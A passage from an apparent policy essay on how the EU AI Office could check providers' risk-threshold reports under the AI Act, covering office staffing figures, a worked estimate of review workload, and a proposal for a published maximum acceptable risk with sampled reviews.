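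These are good reasons to let developers choose the tests, but weaker reasons to let them choose how much risk the public should bear. The number of deaths people are willing to accept does not change whenever a new model comes out. A common limit would also prevent two providers from reaching opposite conclusions about the same model just because one tolerates more risk. The regulator would still have to check the providers' estimates.

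Checking threshold tests requires staff. In *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, Stan (2026) reported in July that the AI Office unit responsible for the most advanced models had 36 staff. Pisonero Hernández, writing for the news agency Agence Europe, counted more broadly and reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. The code's chairs had called for 100 in the safety unit. The AI Office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, but these experts have other jobs.

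A rough calculation with invented workloads shows why this matters. Suppose ten providers each submit reports on three models twice a year, and a proper review takes five people four weeks. The AI Office would then need

10 × 3 × 2 × 5 × 4 = 1,200 weeks of work per year

If each employee works 44 weeks a year, a staff of 36 has 1,584 working weeks available, and reviews would take up about three quarters of them. That would leave little time for investigating incidents or testing models. With 100 staff, the same reviews would take up just over a quarter of the available weeks.

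A small regulator could start with the reports where a mistake would be most dangerous, such as those on models near a provider's highest tier, and examine only a sample of the rest, much as British nuclear inspectors do. The AI Office would need few extra staff to publish a maximum acceptable risk and a minimum level of confidence, but it would need political authority to decide what risk the public should accept. Providers could still choose their own tests and capability thresholds, but they would have to show that these kept the risk below the published maximum.
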